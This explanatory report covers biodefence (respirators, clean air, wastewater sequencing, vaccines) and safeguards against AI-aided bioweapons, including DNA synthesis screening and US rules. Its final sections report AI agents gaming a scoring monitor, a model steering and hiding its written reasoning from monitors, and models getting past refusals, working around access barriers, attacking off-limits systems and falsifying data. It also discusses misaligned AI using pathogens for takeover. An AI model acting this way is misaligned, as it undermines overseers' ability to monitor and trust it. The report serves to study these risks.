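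Studies in military barracks in the 1940s found reductions in airborne pathogens of up to about 10,000-fold. Snyder-Beattie calls this close to a best case and expects about 30-fold in a real building, because fresh air carries the vapour away and may bring more pathogens in. The two figures can describe the same chemical. Suppose that outdoor air is contaminated and enters a room at a rate of *a* room volumes an hour, while the vapour kills pathogens at a rate *k*. The indoor concentration then settles at

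a ÷ (a + k)

of the outdoor one. With *a* at 0.5 and *k* at 14.5, that is one-thirtieth. If somebody sealed the same room completely, no new pathogens would arrive, and the vapour would achieve a 10,000-fold reduction in about 38 minutes. Draughts therefore limit the protection more than the chemistry does.

Snyder-Beattie believes the vapours are extremely safe but would like more research on people who breathe them for months. Nobody has worked out how to redirect the supply in an emergency. This is a concern because, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States made enough alcohol for hand sanitiser but took time to get it to the companies that needed it.

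### Cleanrooms at home

If a pathogen such as mirror bacteria persisted in soil and dust, the air outside would be dangerous even with nobody nearby. People would need rooms that kept out nearly every particle, which hospitals and laboratories already have. A fan blows air in through a fine filter and keeps the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, so air flows out through any cracks. Laboratories keep mice with no working immune system alive this way, and David Vetter, an American boy with a severe immune deficiency, lived for 12 years in sterile enclosures.

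Protecting whole populations with filtered air is still an unsolved problem. Finland and Switzerland have shelters with filtered air for their citizens, but the two countries have only about 0.2% of the world's population. Snyder-Beattie's team has looked into home-made versions. About 60% of American houses have a furnace fan strong enough to push air through a fine filter, and people could perhaps make the filter from the fibreglass insulation in their walls. He says this works in theory but somebody needs to test it.

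By 2026, biosecurity researchers running informal tests had used tape and towels to cut the number of hardest-to-filter particles getting indoors about 30-fold. Their target is a 1,000-fold reduction that untrained households can keep up for at least a week. Reaching it would mean lowering the share of particles that get in from about 3% to 0.1%, so the researchers have to eliminate nearly all the remaining leaks.

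Patel and colleagues calculate a person's total exposure by adding up their exposure during time spent indoors and outdoors, which shows why the shelter matters so much. If someone spends two hours a day outside in a respirator with a protection factor of 100 and the rest in a shelter with a factor of 1,000, their total exposure falls about 570-fold. If the shelter's factor is only 30, exposure falls 32-fold, and a perfect mask would hardly change that.

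For this kind of threat, Patel and colleagues recommend prototypes, tests and answers to basic questions before any purchases. Snyder-Beattie's plan budgets $5 million to $10 million a year. Even a perfect shelter would leave people short of food if the pathogen destroyed crops, so Coefficient Giving's staff also want several industrial countries to increase their food stockpiles by a quarter.

### Early warning

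Masks and filters help only if people know to use them. Metagenomic sequencing could detect a spreading pathogen before anyone falls ill. Technicians collect wastewater, filter out most of the bacteria and human DNA, and sequence the rest. Software then looks for sequences that are new, suspicious or becoming more common.

Snyder-Beattie wants to recognise any new pathogen at least a month before most of the world has caught it. He calculates that if infections double every three days, this means detecting it when 0.1% of people have had it. The logistic curve, a simple model in which an epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect, supports this figure, taking 30 days to get from 0.1% to half the population. Without that slowing, infections would reach half the population after nine doublings, or 27 days, and everyone after ten, or 30 days.

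The delay between taking a sample and convincing a government is a bigger problem. Infections can grow from 0.1% to 1% of the population in ten days. This table uses the logistic curve to show how many days remain before half the population has caught the disease.

| Share infected when the sample is taken | Delay before action | Infections double every 3 days | Infections double every 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
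| 0.1% | None | 30 days | 100 days |
| 0.1% | 10 days | 20 days | 90 days |
| 1% | None | 20 days | 66 days |
| 1% | 10 days | 10 days | 56 days |

Earlier detection gets expensive quickly. Finding a pathogen at a tenth of the prevalence takes roughly ten times as much sequencing. This gains only ten days if the disease doubles every three days, but more than a month if it doubles every ten. Sequencing is therefore most valuable against a slow, silent pathogen, and Snyder-Beattie doesn't expect it to catch a fast one early enough to contain it. These figures hold only if the samples represent the whole population. A pathogen that spreads first where nobody is sampling will have spread further than the samples show.

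SecureBio has the largest pilot network, formerly called the Nucleic Acid Observatory. In November 2025 it had 31 sampling sites in 19 American cities and sequenced about 60 billion pairs of DNA reads a week. Snyder-Beattie had expected that it could detect a pathogen by the time 1% of people had been infected, which he called "not very good". Patel and colleagues recommend nose swabs from 10,000 volunteers and 145 billion reads a day from wastewater at ten major international airports, around 17 times SecureBio's rate if each pair counts as one read. Snyder-Beattie thinks initial programmes could meet his goal for less than about $100 million a year.

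The US government runs a much larger wastewater monitoring system, with 500 to 600 sites, but it tests for a short list of known viruses, so it would not detect a new pathogen. All the sites test for COVID-19, influenza A and RSV (a common respiratory virus), and about 80% also test for measles, bird flu and mpox. Biothreat Radar, a proposed federal programme for unknown threats, did not appear to be operating in early 2026.

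An alarm also has to lead to action. BioWatch, a federal programme that checks the air in American cities for a few dangerous microbes, ran more than seven million tests and reported 149 detections, all from microbes that occur naturally in the environment. After so many detections of this kind, officials may hesitate to act on another. They would have even more reason to hesitate if the alarm came from an unfamiliar genetic sequence that had not made anyone ill. No government has agreed in advance which finding would trigger which response.

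### Vaccines and drugs

The first three pillars only provide time, so a vaccine or drug would have to end the emergency. A vaccine exposes the immune system to a harmless piece of the pathogen so that the body learns to attack the real thing. Antibiotics and most antivirals attach to a part that the pathogen needs and block it. Snyder-Beattie suspects that anything able to copy itself must have parts that some molecule could block, which would favour defenders in the long run, but he calls this speculative.

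The best evidence on how quickly vaccines can be developed comes from COVID-19. The first vaccine took 326 days to reach authorisation, faster than any before it. CEPI, the vaccine coalition, wants to reduce this to 100 days. Companies designed their COVID-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genome because researchers had studied related viruses for two decades and already knew which protein to target. For a pathogen with no well-studied relative, CEPI suggests 200 or 300 days.

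Even a vaccine ready in 100 days would come too late without other defences. Snyder-Beattie notes that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected about 80% of China's population within six weeks. A month's warning would still leave a gap of 70 days before a 100-day vaccine, and 170 days before a 200-day one. Respirators would have to last through that gap. One set of filters would comfortably last 100 days, but a wait as long as the one for a COVID-19 vaccine would require a second set.

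It may be impossible to develop a vaccine quickly for some pathogens. After 40 years of work, there is still no vaccine against HIV, which attacks the immune cells that vaccines rely on. Bacteria are generally harder to vaccinate against than viruses, and the anthrax vaccine takes five doses. Australian researchers accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Drugs could not easily replace vaccines. Snyder-Beattie estimates that if American factories made nothing but antibiotics for people exposed to mirror bacteria, they could protect about a tenth of the population.

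A newer approach gives the body instructions for making specific antibodies, so it doesn't have to develop them through an immune response. Moderna tested this in adults in 2021 against the chikungunya virus, using an antibody altered to last longer, with a half-life of 69 days. If the approach worked for other diseases, scientists would need to know only which antibodies stop the pathogen, not how to provoke the right immune response. But viruses can escape antibodies by mutating. Omicron and its descendants eventually became resistant to every antibody treatment that regulators had authorised for COVID-19, so a new treatment would probably need several antibodies that target different parts of the virus.

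Medical defences cost far more than the other three pillars. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent well over $1 billion on more than 300 million doses of vaccine against one disease, smallpox. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2021) estimated that an ambitious American programme to end pandemics would cost about $10 billion a year. Snyder-Beattie's first three pillars would cost around $720 million over two years at his own prices, or about $1.7 billion if respirators cost $50 each. But governments and drug companies already spend heavily on medicines, partly because medicines sell in normal times, so a small donor can probably make less difference there.

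### Ordinary disease and the worst cases

Most of these defences would be useful even if nobody released an engineered pathogen. Vaccine technology has the clearest everyday benefits, and cleaner air should reduce ordinary infections too. SecureBio's sequencing has found measles in wastewater from a Hawaiian county and West Nile virus in Missouri, where doctors confirmed cases. In one Missouri city it found influenza C, which doctors rarely test for, at about the same level as influenza A.

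More respirators would have helped in 2020. The National Academies' *Building Resilience into the Nation's Medical Product Supply Chains* (2022) cites estimates that shortages of protective equipment may have killed 1,000 to 2,000 American health staff and other essential workers, at a cost of $5 billion to $10 billion. A $1.5 billion stockpile of respirators would have paid for itself in that one pandemic if it had prevented 15 to 30% of the loss. It might not have prevented that much, since workers who could expect to survive COVID-19 had less reason to wear an uncomfortable mask all day than they would in a deadlier pandemic.

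Home cleanrooms, sealed suits and food grown without farmland matter almost entirely for pathogens that persist in the environment, such as mirror bacteria. Against a virus that passes only between people, Snyder-Beattie says, distance and protective equipment would be enough for a while, and nobody would need to seal their windows. The cleanroom research accounts for less than 3% of his budget for the first three pillars, so a donor who doubts that mirror bacteria will ever exist can leave it out and still fund nearly all of the rest.

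The plan would be weakest if a biological attack coincided with another disaster. Soviet planners intended to use biological weapons after a nuclear strike, when there might be no electricity for fans and no working laboratories. A hostile AI might combine a pathogen with cyberattacks or drones, and many more people might then have to leave shelter to fight back. Respirators already in people's homes would still work, but Snyder-Beattie accepts that the plan as a whole is not robust to such combinations.

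## Measures that serve both causes

Respirators and clean air protect people after a pathogen is loose, whoever made it. Other measures are meant to stop people from using AI to make one. They apply to chatbots, biological AI models that design sequences, companies that make DNA, and the records that each of these keeps.

### Refusals and classifiers

AI companies train chatbots to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. Chatbots sometimes answer requests they should refuse, so several companies also run classifiers, separate AI models that check the user's messages and the chatbot's replies and cut off the exchange if they detect dangerous biology. A company can update a classifier without retraining the chatbot.

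In early 2025 Anthropic reported a test with about 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get forbidden information from one of its models. Without classifiers 86% of the attempts succeeded, and with them 4.4% did. The classifiers also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. This is good evidence that classifiers stop most unsophisticated attempts, but the test used a fixed set of attempts, and a persistent person can adapt.

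Blocking an AI model's answer prevents an attack only if the answer would have helped the attacker. Suppose a group has a 5% chance of making a weapon without AI and a 7% chance with it. A classifier that blocked every harmful answer would lower the chance from 7% to 5%, removing 29% of the risk. If AI raised the group's chance to 20%, the same classifier would remove 75% of the risk. The value of these safeguards therefore depends on uplift, the amount by which AI raises an attacker's chance of success. Uplift was small in the one large laboratory trial of novices and may be larger with newer models.

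Companies and governments also have to decide which abilities to test for and block. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* advises CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, to start from the worst outcomes and work back to the abilities that would lead to them. Otherwise testers may spend a lot of effort on less serious risks.

The main weakness of refusals and classifiers is that they don't restrict anyone who runs an open-weight model, and such models catch up with the best closed ones, probably in months rather than years. The safeguards still help somewhat because they delay when anyone can use a given ability without supervision. A six-month delay helps a lot if governments use it to buy respirators and enforce screening, but very little otherwise.

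### Vetted access to biological models and data

An AI model that designs proteins or genomes doesn't hold a conversation, so its developer can't simply train it to decline a request in words. The developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. The developers of Evo 2, one of the models used to create the AI-designed phages, left out viruses that infect animals and plants. A developer can also give the model only to researchers whose identity and purpose it has checked.

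*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) includes removing hazardous information and filtering the inputs and outputs of biological design tools among its seven priorities. These recommendations are based on judgement, and no trial has measured how many attacks they would prevent. The case for vetting users depends on how few people need the riskiest tools. If a few hundred laboratories have a good reason to design viruses that infect people, checking each of them is manageable, whereas checking every chatbot user is not.

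Vetting can also widen access for people working on defenses. A vaccine researcher may need answers that a classifier blocks, and companies have begun to give vetted researchers less restricted models under names such as "trusted access".

The weakness of vetted access is that many capable biological models are already public, and their developers can't recall them.

### How synthesis screening works

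A design has no effect until somebody makes it. Most laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, and those that screen orders do so in stages. Software first compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, staff look into the customer, their institution and the intended use, then fill, delay or reject the order.

Nucleic acid screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically, and to the screening software that private groups developed in the following years. Many companies later agreed on a common procedure through an industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

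In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, argues that Congress should make screening compulsory. Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so under a voluntary system a company that skips it may win the business. Gammack has a commercial interest in a compulsory rule, which would impose the same costs on his less careful competitors, but his account of the incentive is convincing. Hopkins (2026) favours binding rules in the policy brief *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, but also lists regulatory capture, where an industry shapes rules to suit itself, among the dangers.

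People from both causes support compulsory screening. Life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials jointly called for it on 3 June 2026, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* adds that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind backed the letter. This was easy for them to support, since DNA companies would bear nearly all the cost.

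Nobody can count the attacks that screening DNA orders has prevented, because most people who mean harm would never place an order they expected a company to reject. The evidence for screening is therefore indirect. Nearly every route from a digital design to a living pathogen needs genetic material, and there are far fewer companies that make DNA than people who can use a chatbot.

Sentinel Bio, the biosecurity funder that helped pay for the Active Site trial, has set targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026). It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. That would help a great deal against an attacker who chose a supplier at random,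 but not against one who knew which suppliers to avoid. Another target is therefore to keep the weak suppliers hard to identify.

Screening methods fall behind as AI design and laboratory techniques improve, so somebody has to fund constant updates. Monrad and colleagues are committed to screening but say they would give it lower priority if it became much less reliable.

### The American rules of November 2026

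The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) recommended that suppliers screen purchases, and described screening as a way to reduce misuse of biotechnology that AI makes possible. President Trump ordered a replacement in 2025, but it arrived 15 months late. According to Ram's *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (2026), suppliers would have to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, not only those that resemble something on a list, from 13 October 2026. The government had promised guidance on how to do this but had not issued it by early October.

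The White House published the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, as well as benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA inside a laboratory), only from certified suppliers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers (*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*).

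To qualify, a supplier must

- screen every order above a minimum length with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked
- verify who its customers are
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

New benchtop machines will have to refuse any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the method for identifying them, and will test suppliers by trying to get orders past them. The rules come into force in stages and apply fully from October 2027.

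The penalties are the biggest change. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. This gives universities a strong reason to supervise what their staff buy.

But the policy doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals that take no federal money. A supplier that serves both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, since running two systems is a nuisance, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to start screening. This gap matters because a sect or a lone attacker would be unlikely to hold a federal research grant. The policy would hinder such attackers mainly if it led suppliers to screen all their customers.

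Biosecurity specialists gave the policy qualified praise. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt thinks the policy will make it harder to misuse DNA, though he finds some of its wording vague and expects a lot of extra work for safety officers at research institutions. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy encourages but doesn't require the makers of older benchtop machines to take them back. Endy also doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much so quickly, and the policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funds.

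Congress could extend the rules to all gene synthesis companies. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require these companies to screen orders and customers. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a similar House bill and require binding rules within a year of enactment. A law would also last longer than the November policy, which a future president can revise.

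Even a complete American law would leave out foreign suppliers. ChinaTalk reports that about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, and argues that screening is a good subject for talks between the two governments because neither would have to give up anything important. Hopkins expects an American law to have some effect abroad even without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet American standards. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on their own rules.

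### Monitoring

Someone whose dangerous request is refused can try elsewhere, but reporting such requests makes each attempt risky for them. Under the new American policy, approved screening systems will send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. AI companies already look for suspicious accounts, and Anthropic's published misuse cases came from such searches.

Combining reports from different companies can reveal suspicious patterns that no single company would see, such as a chatbot conversation, a DNA order and a purchase of laboratory services that might each look innocent alone. Monrad and colleagues are starting a programme to look for such signs among contract laboratories, automated laboratories and suppliers of biological materials, and they want better ways to pass warnings to the police. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions* suggests checking the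 logs of the AI tools used to create a design before anyone makes the DNA.

This plan is sensible, but there is very little evidence so far that it works. Serious attempts are so rare that nearly every alarm will be false. Suppose ten real attackers are among ten million customers, and a system catches nine of them while wrongly flagging one innocent customer in a thousand. Investigators would have to look into about 10,000 people, only nine of whom would be attackers. Combining several independent signals helps mainly by shrinking that list.

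Monitoring misses whatever people do on their own equipment. If it misses the preparations for an attack, the last chance to notice the attack is the outbreak itself. The Belfer Center at Harvard considers public health systems too slow, because they often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread.

### RAND's layers

In August 2026 RAND published a strategy of nine measures that doesn't rely on any single one of them. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) explains that the measures restrict dangerous information, make materials harder to obtain, detect signs of misuse and deter people from trying. The strategy's lead author, Steph Guerra, told RAND's podcast that AI could add to biological risk by helping people acquire weapons, get round controls on materials, or design pathogens that don't exist in nature.

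The arithmetic of layers is attractive. If each of nine measures stopped only a fifth of the plots that reached it, and each worked independently, the share of plots that got past all nine would be

0.8⁹ = 13%

Layers of defence are unlikely to be independent in practice, because an attacker skilled enough to get past one is more likely to get past the next. If one group in five could get past all of them, at least 20% of plots would succeed however many layers a government added. Those groups would probably also be the most dangerous, so layers should reduce the number of attempts more than they reduce expected deaths.

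RAND's worst cases are events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. That means about 70 million deaths, or less than 1% of humanity, based on the count of confirmed deaths that Guerra uses. The forecasting studies' threshold for a global catastrophe is more than ten times higher. The strategy may well help against such an event too, but RAND didn't set out to prevent extinction specifically.

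Guerra also told Axios that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. This is a reason to build the layers now, because several, such as compulsory screening, take years to put in place.

### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit organisation with £100 million of public money. OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds biological AI models, will contribute expertise and tools. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reprints the government's announcement.

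The lab's first tasks are to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. *Silicon meets DNA*, in Hindustan Times, describes a second aim, to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but the announcement emphasises defence. The AI Security Institute will continue to judge how dangerous AI models are, and receives another £120 million in the same package, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. This separation is useful because a lab that depends on gifts from AI companies would have a conflict of interest in judging their products.

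The public money is substantial for the field. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Jacob Reid, Bloomberg, 2026) puts it at $134 million, though it gives the original currency as euros instead of pounds. Over four years, that would be about $33 million a year, close to the $40 million foundations gave for worst-case biosecurity in 2024. A further £65 million will go to surveillance and to medical defences against priority pathogens.

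The companies' £200 million in credits is harder to value. Credits let the lab use the companies' models without paying, so they cost the companies only the computing the lab uses, which may cost much less than the listed price. Credits also can't pay for laboratory staff, freezers or clinical trials. Adding the two sums and calling it a £300 million lab would therefore exaggerate its resources.

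The lab is too new to have results, and AI can speed up only some of the steps in making a vaccine.

### Which measure acts on which route

A pathogen could cause a catastrophe by three routes. People might make it without AI, people might make it with AI's help, or a misaligned AI might use it as a weapon. This table shows which of these routes each measure should affect, judging by how it works. Nobody has measured most of these effects.

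| Measure | Biology without AI | People aided by AI | Misaligned AI using pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | None | Useful on models that the developer controls | Useful only if the classifier is separate from the misaligned system |
| Vetted access to biological models and data | None | Useful for models that aren't already public | Useful if the AI can't steal or build such a model |
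| Synthesis screening | Useful | Useful | Useful while the AI needs outside suppliers |
| Monitoring of AI use | None | Useful on company servers | Useful if people read the records in time |
| Monitoring of suppliers and laboratories | Useful | Useful | Useful while the AI needs outside laboratories |
| Respirators, clean air, early detection, vaccines | Useful | Useful | Useful against this method of attack only |

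Safeguards inside AI models do nothing about an attacker who doesn't use AI. Measures that depend on physical things, such as DNA and air, act on all three routes. Commenting on the new American rules, Gronvall supports screening but wants more money for vaccines, hospitals and other preparations that would help in any pandemic, natural or man-made.

### Counting the same benefit twice, or not at all

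The value of a measure that acts on several routes is easy to misjudge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first two routes carry 1 percentage point of risk each and the third carries 4. Suppose also that biological defences halve the risk from each of the first two and cut the risk from the third by a quarter.

| Route | Risk before | Risk after | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology without AI | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
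| People aided by AI | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Misaligned AI using pathogens | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The defences remove 2 points. A biosecurity funder who leaves out misaligned AI would count only 1, and so undervalue the defences by half. An AI safety funder who counts both routes that involve AI would count 1.5. Adding the two funders' figures gives 2.5, which is too high because both include the half-point from people aided by AI. Adding up a measure's effect route by route, and counting each route once whichever cause it belongs to, avoids these errors.

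The 2 points are probably still too many, because a misaligned AI that couldn't use a pathogen might do something else. Let *s* be the share of its blocked biological attacks that it replaces with another method that works just as well. The defences then remove

1 + (1 − *s*)

points. If the AI replaces half of its blocked attacks, the total falls to 1.5. If it replaces four-fifths, the total is 1.2, and if it always finds another way, the defences are worth only the 1 point that the biosecurity funder counted. Human attackers can switch methods too, but few other weapons available to a small group could kill as many people.

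Other safety work also lowers the benefit of these defences. If AI researchers first cut the risk from the third route from 4 points to 2, the defences would remove a quarter of 2 points, or half a point, instead of a whole point. So if two funders each calculate their own benefit as if the other did nothing, the sum of their estimates will be more than they achieve together.

These numbers make the third route unusually large. Ajeya Cotra's estimates of the two risks give a more typical case. The midpoints of her ranges are 25% for AI and 2% for biology. Cotra calls bioweapons "just one path to AI takeover", so this example assumes that only a tenth of the AI risk, or 2.5 percentage points, runs through pathogens. Biodefence that halves the risk from biology removes 1 point. If it also blocks a quarter of the AI risk that runs through pathogens, it removes another 0.6 points, or 0.3 if the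 AI succeeds another way in half of the blocked cases. Counting the third route then makes biodefence about 30 to 60% more valuable. That could decide a close comparison, but it is small compared with the disagreements about the size of the two risks.

### Whether biodefence is AI safety work

The best reason to treat biodefence as AI safety work is that it doesn't depend on understanding AI. A respirator works the same way whether or not anyone has worked out how to give AI systems the right aims, and engineers can test it today. Biodefence would also remain in place if every safeguard inside the AI companies failed, so an AI safety donor who expects such a failure has a reason to fund it to limit the damage.

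Defences might also prevent an attack by making it pointless. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, as opposed to deterrence by punishment, which relies on fear of retaliation. Punishment works badly as a deterrent to biological attacks because victims may never learn who was responsible. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense finds that the United States is still not fully ready to identify the source of the next attack, according to a summary of its paper in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) propose a related US strategy based on the country's ability to withstand an attack.

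A simple model shows when denial works. An attacker who gains *B* from success, has a chance *p* of succeeding and pays a cost *c* to try will go ahead if

*p* × *B* > *c*

Suppose an attack would cost the attacker a tenth of what they would gain if it succeeded, so that an attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 10%. Defences that lower the chance from 40% to 20% halve the expected harm but deter nobody, while defences that lower it to 5% end the attempts. A half-finished programme may therefore deter nobody, although it still saves lives if an attack comes.

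A misaligned AI might be easier to deter than a sect. It would probably estimate its chances carefully, and a failed attack could expose it and lead people to shut it down, which makes *c* large. A sect that wants to die with everyone else has much less to lose. Protection would also weaken the AI's position if it wanted to bargain, because a threat to release a pathogen is less effective against people who can survive it.

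The first argument against relying on biodefence to reduce the danger from AI is that an AI system could switch to another method. Blocking its best option would set it back only by the difference between that option and the next best. If a cyberattack on power stations would serve it almost as well as a pathogen, even excellent biodefence would hardly change its decision. Work that gives AI systems safe aims, or detects unsafe ones, would reduce the danger from every method, including a gradual takeover with few deaths, which biodefence couldn't prevent.

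Denial may also be hard to achieve in biology. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a blog post about RAND's research, describes a 2025 report in which Casey Aveggio and colleagues concluded that biology currently favours the attacker. Andrew Snyder-Beattie thinks the defender can win. They could both be right, Aveggio and colleagues about today's defences and Snyder-Beattie about the ones he wants to build, but then nobody can rely on denial until those defences exist. Deterrence also requires the attacker to know about the defences, and an attacker who does can plan around them.

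A donor who credits AI safety with the benefits of biodefence measures such as respirators also has to count existing biodefence spending as AI safety spending. On Gregory Lewis's adjusted figure, that would add about $1 billion a year and make AI safety look far less neglected.

The label matters less to a donor who compares projects directly. They can credit a respirator stockpile with a modest benefit against hostile AI, reduced because the AI could switch to another method of attack, and still ask whether the same money would do more in AI control research. Synthesis screening is probably worth funding under either heading, because one rule covers all three routes and costs AI developers almost nothing.

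## Evidence that AI safety work reduces risk

Nobody has measured how much AI safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. Researchers have measured how often AI models lie, cheat or ignore limits, and how often monitoring detects it. Governments and companies have adopted rules, but most are too recent to have had much effect. How much any of this matters for preventing catastrophe depends on whether results from today's models carry over to more capable ones.

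### Automated researchers and ten kinds of misbehaviour

One of the most encouraging technical results of 2026 came from research done by AI agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to retrain small open-weight models that misbehaved. The researchers chose ten kinds of failure, including deception, power seeking, leaking private information and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Anthropic makes Claude, and two of the three researchers worked at the company or in its fellowship programme.

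For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and wrote up a proposed training method before seeing any results. It then had about 30 minutes on one chip to train the model. A separate program scored the retrained model on three to five public tests, whose questions the agents never saw. The program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

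The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

Anthropic reports that the agents' work on deception achieved 85% of the possible improvement, compared with 20% for human researchers. Retraining that raised a model's honesty from 40% to 91%, for example, would achieve 85% because it would gain 51 of the missing 60 points. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when progress is uneven. Improvements of 80%, 80% and 10% give a combined score of 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%.

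For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model on an extra test that the agents didn't know about. The model also misbehaved less in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool that plays out hostile conversations with a model. The agents needed a variety of tests, because methods they had developed against a single test did not generalise.

The comparison with people favors the agents, which tried roughly 150 methods and kept the best. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each and submitted ideas for seven of the failures, but they couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it scored. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, but for three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact. This is good evidence that agents can easily search through many methods, but weaker evidence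 that they have better ideas than people.

### Whether the fixes work on stronger models

Most of the retrained models had 2 to 4 billion parameters, and the largest had 7 billion. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In week-long runs, agents reduced all ten failures at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters.

In the test closest to the situation people worry about, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours and with only 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on a Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the Petri score itself, whereas Petri had been an independent check in the main experiment, so the result may overstate how much the model's behaviour improved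 in general. The two models were also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a capability index.

Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks. They also point out that agents can't work on a failure that nobody has a test for, and that some dangerous failures may appear only during days of independent work, which would make each experiment slow and expensive.

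A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts. This is only mildly reassuring, since the researchers say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Advanced AI models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer, and a second model can read it for signs of cheating or deception. This might reveal a model that behaves well only because it expects to be checked.

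OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the method became less reliable with Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026. In OpenAI's tests, Astra does a task and a monitor answers a question about it, such as whether a hint changed Astra's answer or whether Astra exploited a flaw in the scoring. OpenAI scores the monitor on both catching misbehaviour and correctly clearing innocent cases. Monitors that saw only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions generally did worse too, but those that saw only actions did better.

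The main cause was that Astra writes less. Its reasoning is often short or even empty, and the gap mostly closes when it writes more. In two sets of tasks, a gap remained even then. Something in the task had influenced Astra's answers, but the explanation in its reasoning was different.

Astra also has more control over its written reasoning. OpenAI told models to follow rules about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 obeyed the rule in only 1.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, but Astra did so in 60.9%. When OpenAI told it to think about something other than the question, Astra described a mug on a sunlit desk and still answered correctly. A model with this ability could write reasoning that hides what it is doing. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary text, so a plan that takes a lot of thought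 should still be partly visible in what it writes. But the length of the tasks Astra can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

OpenAI is still investigating the cause but is fairly sure it isn't Astra's new "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the design still worried them because they feared other companies would take it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

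### Better behaviour, weaker checks

OpenAI also concludes that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. The table shows results from OpenAI's own tests and, in the last row, from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get past a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
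| Attacked an off-limits system during a very hard cybersecurity task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Falsified data in a research task | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs |

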